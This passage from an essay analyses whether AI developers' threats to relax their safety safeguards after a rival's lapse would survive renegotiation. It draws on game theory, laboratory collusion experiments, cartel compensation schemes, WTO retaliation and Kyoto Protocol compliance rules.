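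The developers would therefore have to agree in advance which two may respond. Each would want to be chosen, since a punisher gets 3 and a bystander gets 0.5. A public draw or a rota would decide it, though a company under pressure from its investors might not wait its turn. A bystander might also mistake the two authorised relaxations for new lapses. A clause that refers only to what rivals have released, and not to why, would then let the bystander relax its safeguards too.

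### A known last round

The analysis so far assumes that the developers never reach a round they know to be the last. If A and B did reach such a round, restraint would unravel backwards from it, even without renegotiation.

That result is specific to games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have only one equilibrium when played once. In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1993) find that as a game with a fixed end gets longer, its renegotiation-proof payoffs settle either on a single point or on a connected stretch of the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes for which no alternative is better for every player. For A and B, the payoffs settle on a single point, 1 each.

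Ray's definition works backwards from the last round, where the players rule out any equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. They then work out which outcomes the remaining equilibria can support in the round before, rule out the inferior ones again, and repeat this back to the first round. A punishment can survive this process if the last round has two equilibria that the players rank differently.

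Suppose that in the last round A and B can each release a final, very powerful system. A developer that releases alone gets 6 and the other gets 1. If both release, the danger is so great that each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 3. Each developer wants to release only if the other does not, so there are two equilibria without randomising, one favouring each developer. They agree that if one of them lapsed in the round before, the other will release. Otherwise a fair draw will decide who releases, which is worth 3.5 to each on average. If B lapses, it gains 2 immediately but loses 2.5 in the last round, so it has no net gain if δ is at least 0.8. A has no reason to renegotiate after B lapses, because A gets 6.

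Such cooperation can still break down at regular intervals. In one of Ray's examples, a lender threatens to steer a borrower who defaults into a worse project. The lender earns the same from either project, so it has no reason to relent, and each extra round remaining strengthens the threat and supports a larger loan. But the worse project can use only a limited amount of money. Once the loan exceeds that limit, carrying out the threat would hurt the lender too, and the two would agree to drop it. With one more round to go, the loan falls back to its single-round size, and the build-up starts again.

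### A race that may end after any round

AI developers are more likely to face an end whose date nobody knows. Suppose the race ends after each round with probability h, perhaps because one developer wins outright, a government takes over or a disaster stops everyone. If payoffs stop at that point, a developer weighs the next round by δ(1 − h) instead of δ. In the two-developer game, one round of penance deters a lapse if

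δ(1 − h) ≥ 2/3

With δ at 0.95, h can be at most about 0.30. The table gives the same calculation for other responses.

| Response to a lapse | Weight needed on the next round | Largest h when δ is 0.95 | Average length of the race at that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of penance | 0.67 | 0.30 | 3.4 rounds |
| Two rounds of penance | 0.58 | 0.39 | 2.5 rounds |
| Permanent mutual relaxation, if nobody renegotiates | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2.1 rounds |
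| Penance-m with two of five developers punishing | 0.75 | 0.21 | 4.8 rounds |

The last row uses the five-developer payoffs, so it is not directly comparable with the others. In the two-developer game, no punishment can keep both developers restrained in every round if h stays above 0.47.

These limits are too high because they ignore what the winner gets. Suppose a developer that is ahead when the race ends gets 10 more than it would from a tie, and one that is behind gets 10 less. If B lapses now, it gains 2, plus a chance h of gaining another 10. If B does penance, it loses 3, plus a chance h of losing another 10, but it reaches the penance only if the race is still going. With δ at 0.95, the largest workable h falls from 0.30 to about 0.17.

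Restraint also fails if everyone foresees a round after which the chance h will stay above about 0.76. The developers cannot sustain any restraint from then on, so they have nothing left to threaten in the round before. Restraint therefore fails in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one, as it does when the last round is known.

Cheaper safeguards would make a common standard easier to sustain. *A Full Participation Agreement on Global Emission Reduction through Strategic Investments* (Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann, 2011) shows that one country can make a climate agreement possible by paying for research that lowers everyone's costs, provided it gives the technology away. In the five-developer example, no version of Penance-m works when h is 0.4 and safeguards cost 2.5. If research cut the cost to 1.5, a single punisher would be enough. A developer that published a cheap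 method of monitoring its models might do more for a common standard than one that threatened to relax its safeguards.

### How many rounds may remain

Recent forecasts suggest that few rounds remain. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a research group, one forecaster moved the median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly.

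Suppose that milestone ended the race and arrived about a year from now, somewhat earlier than mid-2028. The developers would then have four three-month rounds or two six-month rounds. If those are averages, h is 0.25 for three-month rounds and 0.5 for six-month rounds. In the two-developer game without a prize, one round of penance works when h is 0.25, but nothing works when h is 0.5.

But the milestone might not end the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an illustrative figure of 1.5 years to get from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, going at full speed. That would be six three-month rounds, or an h of about 0.17, which is just within the limit even with the prize.

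Deterrence depends on how quickly developers can notice a lapse and respond. If they need six months rather than three, a race of a given length has half as many rounds, and an offender benefits from its lapse for twice as long. Requiring a long internal review weakens the deterrent effect of a company's clause, but a hasty review makes mistaken punishment more likely.

The same post proposes something like a relaxation clause for governments. The US government would cap the risk that US companies may run, and could relax the cap if China accelerated. In the post's example, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation that still keeps the US ahead of China lowers this to about 40%. With numbers like these, dropping the cap altogether would badly harm the US itself, so China would have reason to doubt that the US would do it.

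### Leads that last

In the penance calculations above, a lapse pays off for one round only. Suppose B releases something it cannot take back, such as a model's weights, and gains an extra g in every later round. One round of penance then deters B only if

2 + gδ/(1 − δ) ≤ 3δ

The maximum g is 0.1 when δ is 0.8 and about 0.045 when δ is 0.95. So above a certain point, more patience makes B harder to deter, because a more patient developer puts more value on a lasting lead.

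Penance can still work if A's turn to relax wipes out B's lead. But the penance then has to last until A catches up, which is not always possible. If B's lapse permanently won it a contract or a group of researchers, there may be no similar one left for A to win.

A lead also changes what each developer wants afterwards. Suppose B's lapse puts it so far ahead that an unrestrained race is now worth 2.6 to it instead of 1. With δ at 0.8, one round of penance followed by restraint is worth only 2.4, so B refuses the penance, even though it still prefers restraint to racing. The refusal also makes the original lapse profitable, because 5 once and 2.6 in every later round gives a discounted average of 3.08.

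If an unrestrained race is worth more than 3 to the leader, it can get more by racing whatever the others do. Its threat to race is then entirely credible, but its promise to stay restrained is not. A leader's relaxation clause is most believable when the leader has the least interest in the agreement.

A laggard has the opposite problem, because it may want restraint restored but be unable to survive the penance. Suppose B might go out of business during the round in which it alone keeps safeguards, and would then get nothing more. With δ at 0.8, B does the penance only if its chance of failure is below about 58%. Above that, it does better by keeping its safeguards relaxed and getting 1 per round while it can. A could offer a milder penance, but if it is too mild, weak developers will have less to fear from a lapse than strong ones.

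### What models of AI races assume

Several recent models treat AI development as a race over many periods, but none of those described here tests whether the players would call off a punishment. No published work appears to apply renegotiation-proofness to AI developers.

The closest paper is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. Its main results concern strategies that depend only on each firm's current capability and the state of safety research, not on past actions. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe, and a firm that is behind races until it catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium.

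Pacing resembles penance in that the firm in front waits while the other advances, but the leader waits because going further would put its own profits at too much risk. The other firm therefore has no past offence to forgive, which may make pacing more robust than a relaxation clause where the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of racing later can support restraint now. The firms could renegotiate that threat away, however, if both still preferred pacing when the time came to race.

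The objection is stronger against Gan's model of two countries that agree to pause. If one advances and monitoring catches it in time, both go back to racing. Suppose, with the payoffs used above, that a country gets 5 by advancing undetected, 3 under the agreement and 1 in a race. By Gan's formula, monitoring deters a breach if it has at least a 50% chance of catching it in time. But both countries would prefer to return to the agreement after a breach. If they did, a country that advanced would get 5 if it escaped detection and 3 if it was caught, so it would gain from advancing unless detection were certain. Better monitoring would not help unless the country that was caught was also penalized for the breach.

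In some models, racing is not a dilemma within a single round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, while two that both develop safely get 1 each. Companies that develop unsafely also risk losing everything at the end of the game. Safety is better for both only if the maximum risk is above about 13%. Below that level, the two have no mutual restraint worth restoring, and a threat to develop unsafely would not deter either of them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends this game to more than two companies. Its race has a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

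*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more hopefully that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If each country wanted to stop whenever the others did, as in a trust dilemma, none would need to threaten the rest.

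## Laboratory experiments on punishment and renegotiation

The theory predicts that players who can talk after a lapse will call off matching punishments, and will then cooperate less because they have little to fear. Economists have tested this by paying people to play games with more than one round. Most experiments are about price fixing, where two firms that both charge a high price are like A and B under mutual restraint. The public gains when a cartel breaks down, whereas it loses when an agreement on safeguards does.

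### When talking costs money

The US Sherman Act forbids firms to discuss prices. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that this may help firms collude, whereas economists had concluded that it makes collusion harder. If a law makes meetings only somewhat costly, firms can still meet to set up a cartel but will find it harder to renegotiate a punishment. She suggests this could also explain why the legislature chose small penalties.

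A version for A and B shows why the cost has to be moderate. Suppose δ is 0.8, the developers must meet to agree on mutual restraint, and they punish a lapse with two rounds of mutual relaxation. The first meeting raises each developer's payoff from 1 to 3 in every round, a gain worth 10 after discounting. A meeting after a lapse raises it from 1 to 3 for only two rounds, a gain worth 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If a meeting costs each developer 5, they will hold the first one but not the second, so the punishment goes ahead. At a cost of 2 they would hold both meetings, and at a cost of 12 neither.

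Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *Do antitrust laws facilitate collusion?*, tested the idea on pairs of subjects who set prices repeatedly and could send each other non-binding messages. Messages were free in one version, cheap in another and expensive in a third. Subjects who had to pay sent fewer messages, kept to their agreements better and charged significantly higher prices. McCutcheon predicted this outcome, but Andersson and Wengström write that their results "do not support the mechanism" she proposed. Their 2004 working paper had described the results as support for her prediction. Costly messages may have helped for another reason, for example because a subject who pays to propose a high price may seem more serious about it.

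The theoretical support for McCutcheon's mechanism also depends on an unrealistic assumption about prices. Andersson (2008), in *Bargaining and Communication in Games*, notes that weak renegotiation-proofness rules out all collusion between two price-setting firms if they can choose any price and don't randomise. If prices can move only in fixed steps, as they do in practice, it rules out none of the relevant outcomes that subgame-perfect equilibrium allows.

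### Cooper and Kühn's two-stage game

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) designed a game for which the theory makes a precise prediction. Two subjects each choose a Low, Medium or High price, learn the result, and then choose again with different payoffs. The table shows the most important outcomes.

| Choices | First-stage payoffs | Second-stage payoffs |
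|---|---|---|
| Both High | 60 each | 120 each |
| Both Medium | 45 each | 90 each |
| Both Low | 15 each | 30 each |
| One Medium, the other High | 114 and −24 | 96 and 4 |

If the subjects played just the first stage, the only equilibrium would be for both to choose Low. In the second stage, both choosing High, both choosing Medium and both choosing Low are all equilibria, so the subjects can threaten to play Low in that stage if either cheats in the first.

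A subject who keeps an agreement to play High in both stages earns 180. One who cheats by playing Medium in the first stage earns 144 if both then play Low, 204 if both play Medium and 234 if both play High. Only the threat of playing Low deters cheating, and carrying it out reduces the victim's earnings as much as the cheater's. If the subjects can talk between the stages, they should agree on High whatever happened in the first stage, as in Ray's two-round example, so nobody should collude in the first stage.

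The prediction is this stark because the second stage offers no workable penance. If the first stage were repeated indefinitely, a victim could play Medium while the offender played High, and the victim would earn 114. The offender's best reply would earn it 54, less than the 60 it gets from collusion, so Farrell and Maskin's inequalities would hold. Cooper and Kühn's experiment is therefore a test of matching punishments, and they say that renegotiation need not prevent collusion in other games.

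The subjects were 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. Each played the two-stage game up to 20 times, against a new randomly chosen opponent each time. They could not communicate in the first ten games, and by the tenth only 4% of them chose High in the first stage. The last ten games differed in what subjects could say.

| Communication in the last ten games | Subjects | First-stage choice of High | Victims who still chose High after the other cheated |
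|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Died out | – |
| Fixed messages about the first stage | 68 | Rose, then almost disappeared | 9% |
| Fixed messages about both stages | 74 | Rose, then fell to 12% | 33% |
| Free chat before the first stage | 64 | Rose, fell, then recovered to 72% | 45% |
| Free chat before each stage | 76 | Rose and stayed highest | 65% |

Subjects colluded most when they could chat before each stage, although the theory predicts no collusion in that case. The differences between all five versions were significant at the 1% level.

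### Threats have to be large enough

When subjects could chat only before play, the most effective message was an explicit threat to respond to cheating with Low. Cooper and Kühn estimate that receiving such a threat reduced the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points, while receiving a promise to be trustworthy had no significant effect. Subjects who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent a promise were 19 points less likely. However, people who send these messages may already intend to keep the agreement. Threats became more common as subjects gained experience, which helps explain why collusion recovered.

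Subjects who chose from fixed messages could make the same threat, and they threatened punishment more often than those who chatted. But 90% of their threats were to play Medium, which still leaves a subject who cheats with 204 instead of 180. These threats didn't work, since 65% of subjects who received one cheated on a collusive agreement, compared with 56% of the others. A relaxation clause can likewise fail to deter cheating if it permits too little relaxation.

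### Forgiveness with a reprimand

Subjects who could talk between the stages tried to avoid punishment. After one subject in a pair cheated, at least one of the two proposed High for the second stage in 89% of conversations. Both then played High in 64% of those pairs, compared with 14% of pairs in which neither proposed it. Cheating was therefore profitable, and by the fifteenth and sixteenth games, a subject who cheated on an agreement earned 35 units more on average than one who kept it. Collusion nevertheless remained stable.

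Cooper and Kühn attribute this to victims being able to tell the cheat off in the same conversation. Victims did so in 73% of cases, often harshly. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Like penance, a reprimand hurts the offender without hurting the victim. The victim therefore has no reason to give it up in exchange for a return to cooperation, and can deliver it and then agree to play High.

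The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Of the 76 subjects, 56 never received a reprimand, and they cheated on only 2% of their agreements. Cooper and Kühn suggest that they behaved well to avoid being reprimanded. But most subjects who cheated received a reprimand, so the group who never received one was bound to contain few cheats. Some of them may have been honest anyway. The other 20 subjects cheated on 49% of their agreements, and on 52% after being reprimanded, so reprimands did not reform them. Of the victims who reprimanded a cheat, 42% also punished by choosing a price below High, compared with 22% of victims who sent no reprimand. Subjects may therefore have feared the lower price as well as the reprimand.

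### Why another experiment found the opposite

Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, also studied a two-stage game in which a threat about the second stage could support cooperation in the first. Messages before play increased cooperation when subjects could send no others, but the effect was significantly smaller when they could also send messages between the stages. The 2011 working paper made the stronger claim that early messages had a significant effect only if subjects could not communicate later. In his thesis, Andersson reports less first-stage cooperation when subjects could talk between the stages, and describes this as some support for the theory.

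This supports McCutcheon's assumption that later talks make earlier threats less credible. It conflicts with Cooper and Kühn's main result, since a law that stopped their subjects from talking between the stages would have reduced collusion.

Cooper and Kühn think the difference comes from what the subjects could say. Andersson and Wengström limited the messages, so a victim could not reprimand a cheater. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let subjects with fixed messages send a new message about the second stage after seeing the first-stage result. Collusion did not change. I find their explanation plausible, but the follow-up is a weak test of it. Collusion was already rare among subjects with fixed messages, so renegotiation could not have reduced it much further.

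Cooper and Kühn (2016), in *Communication and Cooperation*, checked two other possibilities. The first was that subjects with fixed messages failed to cooperate because a single exchange gave them too little chance to agree. Allowing more exchanges led to many more agreements but no more cooperation, because the subjects still did not agree on strong enough punishments. The second was that subjects in a two-stage game did not see how the stages were connected. Adding a third stage made little difference to cooperation.

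### Games with no fixed end

A two-stage game makes renegotiation easy to isolate, but A and B do not know which round will be their last. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let pairs of subjects chat in a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.8. Each subject saw a signal of what the other had done, which was correct 90% of the time in the most accurate version. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, report that in this version chat before the first round raised cooperation by 53 percentage points, chat before every round raised it further, and subjects who could chat before every round all adopted lenient, forgiving strategies.

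These results do not contradict renegotiation theory, because penance was possible in this game. Each player got 30 from mutual cooperation and 17 from mutual defection, while a player who defected alone got 37 and left the other with 0. Ignoring signal errors, a player gains 7 by defecting and then loses 30 in one round of penance, or 24 after discounting. A player who refused the penance would gain 17 but lose another 24 a round later if the penance restarted. The victim gets 37 during the penance, so it has no reason to cancel it. The theory therefore allows cooperation to survive however often the players talk.

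Anwar and Georgalos used the same payoffs and the same chance of continuing, but players saw each other's moves without error. Most of the 234 participants played against OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.2. These participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with chat before the first round and 85% with chat before every round. Participants who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted as often with the AI, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

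The AI games offer little evidence about renegotiation because the AI usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little to repair. The games between people allowed chat before every round, so they do not show what would have happened without later talks.

When human participants could chat with the AI before every round, speakers carried out their threats to punish in only half of the 108 cases where the other player defected. They kept well over 90% of their promises to cooperate. The paper's figures suggest that the AI made most of the unfulfilled threats, although the abstract attributes them to the human participants. Only 1.6% of the participants' 849 contributions to these chats contained a threat, or about 14, so the AI must have made more than 90 of the 108.

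Nonverbal communication may also repair cooperation. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, Oudah and Wooders (2026) found that subjects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more after a defection if they could see each other's facial expressions.

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025), cooperation fell as the number of players rose, even though the minimum discount factor needed to sustain it stayed the same. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) found that chat before play raised cooperation in groups of four from near zero to almost complete. But chat did not sustain cooperation when the players were only just patient enough for it to be an equilibrium. Cooperation started at 30% and later fell to 4.4%, and whole groups cooperated in only 0.2% of later rounds. A threat that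 only just deters may therefore fail in practice, which is another reason for A to leave some margin.

### From students to companies

Cooper and Kühn's subjects earned slightly more than $20 on average for a session of up to two hours. At their exchange rate, cheating on an agreement gained a subject about 42 cents, and when both subjects played Low instead of High as punishment, each lost about 69 cents. Larger stakes would increase the temptation to cheat but also give both sides more reason to call off a costly punishment. The experiments do not show which effect would be greater.

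A company might also care less about a reprimand than a student does. Cooper and Kühn point out that business people may feel more responsible to their colleagues than to someone at another firm, and may regard broken agreements as part of the game, as poker players regard bluffing. But a reprimand might matter more to AI developers than to the students, who were anonymous and faced a new opponent in each game. AI developers deal with each other repeatedly, and a public accusation can reach their customers, employees and regulators.

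The outcome also depends on who is in the group. About a quarter of the subjects who could talk between the stages kept cheating despite reprimands. If five developers behaved like five of those subjects picked at random, there would be only about a one in five chance that none of them would cheat persistently. Real developers are not a random sample, and competition may favour firms that care less about disapproval.

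Companies make decisions in groups, which might help. Cooper and Kagel (2023) compared individuals with two-person teams in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The teams learned to cooperate faster, and their cooperation was more stable. Teams often started cooperating first, hoping their opponents would follow. These results may not carry over to companies, because the teams were pairs of students with no shareholders or chain of command.

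In the laboratory, Cooper and Kühn could add talks between the stages while keeping the rest of the game the same, which nobody can do with real companies. The part of their result most likely to apply to AI developers is that people who can talk will often cancel a punishment that hurts them both. Developers would have an additional reason to cancel it, because relaxing their safeguards together could cause a disaster, while a low price in the laboratory endangered nobody.

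The high rate of collusion among subjects who could renegotiate does not make a threat of mutual relaxation more credible. Those subjects explicitly threatened to play Low in only about 2% of conversations before play, compared with 14% when no later talks were possible. If Cooper and Kühn are right, disapproval deterred cheating in place of the threat, and a developer could express disapproval without weakening its own safeguards.

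None of these experiments directly compared penance with a matching mutual punishment. To test this, researchers could let pairs of subjects adopt one of the two rules before an indefinitely repeated game and talk after any lapse. If the theory is right, victims should insist on penance much more often than on mutual punishment.

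## Evidence from cartels, trade disputes and climate treaties

Companies and governments have threatened both to punish violations in kind and to impose something close to penance on violators. Cartels have threatened price wars, which hurt every member, and have also made members that sold too much compensate those that sold too little. Governments have answered breaches of trade rules with tariffs, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change required countries that missed their targets to make deeper cuts later. The records show what companies and governments threatened, whether they went through with it and how much they conceded in talks, but rarely why they dropped a punishment, so none of these cases tests renegotiation theory cleanly.

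### The Sugar Institute

In the late 1920s, the companies that refined most of America's cane sugar formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The Institute made the refiners' business practices uniform so that a secret discount would stand out, but it did not fix prices or output. At the meetings, refiners interpreted the rules, explained moves that others might take for cheating, and worked out whether anyone had cheated.

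Some refiners cheated, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Genesove and Mullin trace this partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents, so the mild response does not prove that the refiners had talked themselves out of a harsher one. It is consistent with Pearce's idea that players who can talk will settle on the mildest punishment that works. It also fits uncertainty about whether a refiner had cheated, since a suspected refiner could explain itself at the next meeting and the others would not want to start a price war over a misunderstanding.

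Later cartels also preferred negotiation to price cuts. *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) examined 41 international cartels that the European Commission had fined. Senior executives usually met two or three times a year to discuss and renegotiate the agreement, and junior staff met more often. In 1981, when the makers of sorbates, a family of food preservatives, thought their German partner Hoechst was selling too much, they moved their autumn meeting forward to June instead of cutting prices.

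That cartel lasted from 1978 to 1996, which the simplest version of the theory does not easily explain. Firms that talk this often should have little to fear if they cheat, and McCutcheon's argument that costly meetings help firms collude suggests they would meet less often. But Levenstein and Suslow concede that they cannot say whether these cartels would have failed without frequent talks.

Some cartels break down into competition that hurts all their members. Six companies divided up the German cement market from at least 1991 until 2002, which gave them more than ten years of practice at reaching agreement. Asker and Nocke (2021), in *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*, report that the cartel still fell apart after one of them built too much capacity and cheated, and that prices dropped by at least 20%.

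However, a price war may be a bargaining tactic rather than a punishment. Levenstein and Suslow describe firms that sell cheaply to show that they want a larger market share. In 1908, for example, a German bromine cartel told the Dow Chemical Company that it would sell in America at half the going price unless Dow accepted its terms. A developer that relaxed its safeguards might likewise be bargaining for a better agreement while claiming to punish a lapse.

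### Making the offender buy

In the early 1990s, the producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, and of citric acid, which is used in food and drink, ran cartels that gave each firm a sales quota. A firm that exceeded its quota in one year had to buy from the firms that had fallen short.

Suppose the cartel price is 100 per tonne and every firm's cost is 60. B sells 1,000 tonnes too many at A's expense and gains 40,000. The next year, B buys 1,000 tonnes from A at 100 and resells them instead of making them itself at 60, so it loses 40,000. The loss comes a year after the gain, so it does not quite deter B. But if B had to cut its price by 10 per tonne to win the extra sales, it gained only 30,000. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the later loss counts as 36,000, which is more than B gained by cheating.

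This resembles penance because the offender's loss benefits the injured firm. A earns 40,000 from the forced sale, so it has a reason to insist on it. The scheme improves on penance in one respect, because cancelling the punishment creates no gain for the firms to share. A forced purchase only moves profit from B to A, whereas one round of penance lowered the developers' combined payoff, which gave B something to offer A for skipping it.

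A cartel member that owes another a purchase can still refuse to buy, and the other cannot sue because the cartel is illegal. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 December 2001* (2001) reports that by the end of 1991 the German citric acid producer Haarmann & Reimer owed the American firm Archer Daniels Midland a purchase of 7,000 tonnes. At a meeting in Jerusalem in May 1992, Haarmann & Reimer was reluctant to pay. The chairman, an executive of the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, told it that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on and harm every member. The German and American firms negotiated separately and completed most of the transaction in the second half of that year.

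Haarmann & Reimer eventually bought about 7,200 tonnes from ADM, an amount it put at less than 2% of its average worldwide sales. The firms bargained hard over amounts and did not compensate for every excess tonne. They waived compensation for 1992 because the differences were small. One buyer, Jungbunzlauer, rejected most of a 900-tonne consignment, alleging poor quality. So the members carried out the punishment, but late and only in part. The chairman's warning also suggests that the punishment was backed by the threat of the cartel's collapse, which would have hurt the injured firms too.

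Jungbunzlauer, an Austrian and Swiss producer, tested that last resort. From 1993 the other members accused it of undercutting the agreed prices. The quota scheme did not directly penalise undercutting. The other members held extra meetings, complained for two years and discussed a new arrangement without Jungbunzlauer, whose chief executive became chairman of the cartel during that time. The European Commission describes no price war against Jungbunzlauer, although the members did agree to one against Chinese producers, who were outside the cartel. In May 1995 the other members told Jungbunzlauer that the agreement would end unless it repaired the damage.

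It is hard to say how much the weak response contributed to the collapse. Chinese imports had grown from 14.2% of the European Community market in 1992 to 23.6% in 1994, which left the cartel's members a smaller part of the market to divide and gave them more reason to cheat. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then raided ADM in June 1995.

The lysine evidence comes partly from secret recordings. *The Fly On The Wall Has Been Bugged* (Hammond, 2001), a speech by a senior US antitrust prosecutor, describes an ADM executive explaining to the other firms why compensation removed the incentive to cheat. At a meeting in January 1995, the members found that their sales for the year were "right on target", which may mean that the threat of compensation worked. But *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) reports that one producer hid 3,500 tons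 from the cartel's auditors and that another admitted giving misleading figures. Some firms may therefore have owed compensation that the others did not know to demand.

The lysine producers also used threats of retaliation when negotiating their quotas. When the Korean firm Sewon demanded a quota of 50,000 tonnes for 1995, ADM said it would cut its American price and raise its sales in Korea from 1,000 tonnes to 5,000. Sewon later reduced its demand, but only to 46,000 tonnes.

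Harrington and Skrzypacz show that compensation can make firms keep to the cartel price and report their sales honestly, provided total demand does not vary too much. They list similar schemes in at least six other industries, and an older one in the International Steel Agreement of 1926. Under that agreement, a country paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above its quota and received $2 for each ton below it. Setting the fine higher than the compensation allowed a stiffer penalty without giving any country a large reward for making accusations.

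Cartel members may agree to drop a punishment even when it benefits the victim. In 1981 the sorbates producer Daicel made another Japanese firm, Chisso, buy 60 to 70 tonnes from it because Chisso had exceeded its quota. The producers then abandoned the penalty at Chisso's request. WRP does not easily explain this, since Daicel had gained from the rule. Perhaps Daicel expected to be the next offender, or valued Chisso's goodwill more than a small sale.

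### Retaliation under World Trade Organization rules

Governments have a more formal system for trade disputes. When a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a dispute, it gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If it does not, the two sides can negotiate compensation, and if that fails, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding limits retaliation to a level equivalent to the harm. The winner must stop retaliating once the offender complies, otherwise removes the harm or reaches a settlement.

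These rules build renegotiation into the punishment, but they also make it mild, because retaliation normally covers only harm that continues after the deadline for compliance. A government can break a rule, litigate for years and then comply by the deadline without facing retaliation. Equivalent retaliation is not always mild, however. In the earlier model with adjustable safeguards, a one-round response equivalent to B's most tempting lapse would be more than twice as large as deterrence required.

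Brazil's dispute with the United States over cotton shows how a government can give up retaliation in exchange for money. Brazil complained in 2002 that American subsidies were depressing the world price of cotton, and it won on appeal in March 2005. The United States changed some programmes, but not enough to comply with the ruling. In August 2009 WTO arbitrators, applying the rules for subsidies, allowed Brazil to retaliate by up to $147.3 million a year for the harm from some of the subsidies, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that would vary from year to year. For 2010 Brazil put the total at about $829 million.

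In March 2010 Brazil published a list of 102 American products on which it would raise tariffs, and prepared to suspend some American patents and copyrights. In April the United States offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil held off. Brazil revived its threat after the American payments stopped in 2013. The two governments settled in October 2014 for a final $300 million, and the tariffs never took effect.

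This is close to the paid settlements in Miller and Watson's model. The annual payment was about 18% of the $829 million in retaliation that Brazil could have imposed in 2010. That comparison exaggerates Brazil's concession, because the $829 million was the value of the trade and rights that Brazil could target, and a tariff costs an exporter less than the full value of the product. Retaliation would also have raised import prices for Brazilian buyers.

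The payments let the United States keep subsidies that it had lost the right to use. Two governments can accept this when the harm falls mainly on their own producers, although in this case cotton farmers in other countries got nothing. A similar deal between AI developers would let B keep its safeguards relaxed as long as it paid A, and the public would bear the risk.

Retaliation is also much easier for some governments than for others. In the WTO dispute over the European Union's rules for importing bananas, arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade a year and Ecuador against $201.6 million. The United States imposed tariffs of 100% on selected goods in 1999 and lifted them in 2001 after a settlement, but Ecuador never used its permission. A large importer can sometimes gain from a tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep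 selling to it, whereas a small importer mostly makes its own imports more expensive. Ecuador was in much the same position as the safety-minded developer that would be harmed by relaxing its own safeguards, although Ecuador could still use its right to retaliate in negotiations.

*Optimal International Trade Agreements and Dispute Settlement Procedures* (Ludema, 2001) brought renegotiation into the theory of tariffs. Governments cooperate through a repeated game, and a dispute procedure lets them negotiate after a breach, so their punishments must be ones they won't negotiate away. *Recurrent Trade Agreements and the Value of External Enforcement* (Klimenko, Ramey and Watson, 2008) argues that governments that keep renegotiating need an outside institution to sustain cooperation. Together, these papers suggest that a dispute body weakens punishments by helping the parties talk, but also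 makes breaches harder to forget by keeping a public record of who broke the rules.

The WTO now does this less well. The United States has blocked appointments to its Appellate Body, so the body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 and was still out of action at the start of 2026. A government that loses a case can appeal to it anyway, which stops the ruling from taking effect and prevents the winner from getting permission to retaliate. Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The European Union has also given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case in this way.

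Outside this system, governments can punish each other on any scale. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods in quick succession until the American rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. In May they agreed to cut both by 115 percentage points. As the theory predicts for a matching punishment, both governments were losing from the tariffs and soon negotiated most of them away. But neither side was enforcing an agreement that the other had just broken, so the episode is better evidence of how such a conflict ends than of whether the threat of one can deter a breach.

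### Kyoto's thirty percent

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Under its compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes of its allowance for the next period for every excess tonne it emitted. It would also have to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell emission permits to other countries.

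On paper this is a sensible punishment, because it requires the offender to cut emissions further without requiring anyone else to cut less, so it would not add to the damage to the climate. It also works like a loan. If cutting a tonne costs the same in both periods and the periods are five years apart, an extra 30% equals interest of about 5.4% a year. A government that discounted the future at a higher rate would rather miss its target and make the cuts later, even if it expected to make all of them, including the extra 30%.

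Governments had little reason to expect the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing an emissions target to be enforced. The penalty deducted a country's excess emissions, plus 30%, from its allowance for the next period. Countries had yet to negotiate that allowance, so an offender could ask for a looser target and cancel the penalty out. The protocol also required a formal amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one. No other country would punish an offender that ignored the extra 30%, which is the problem Barrett's models address.

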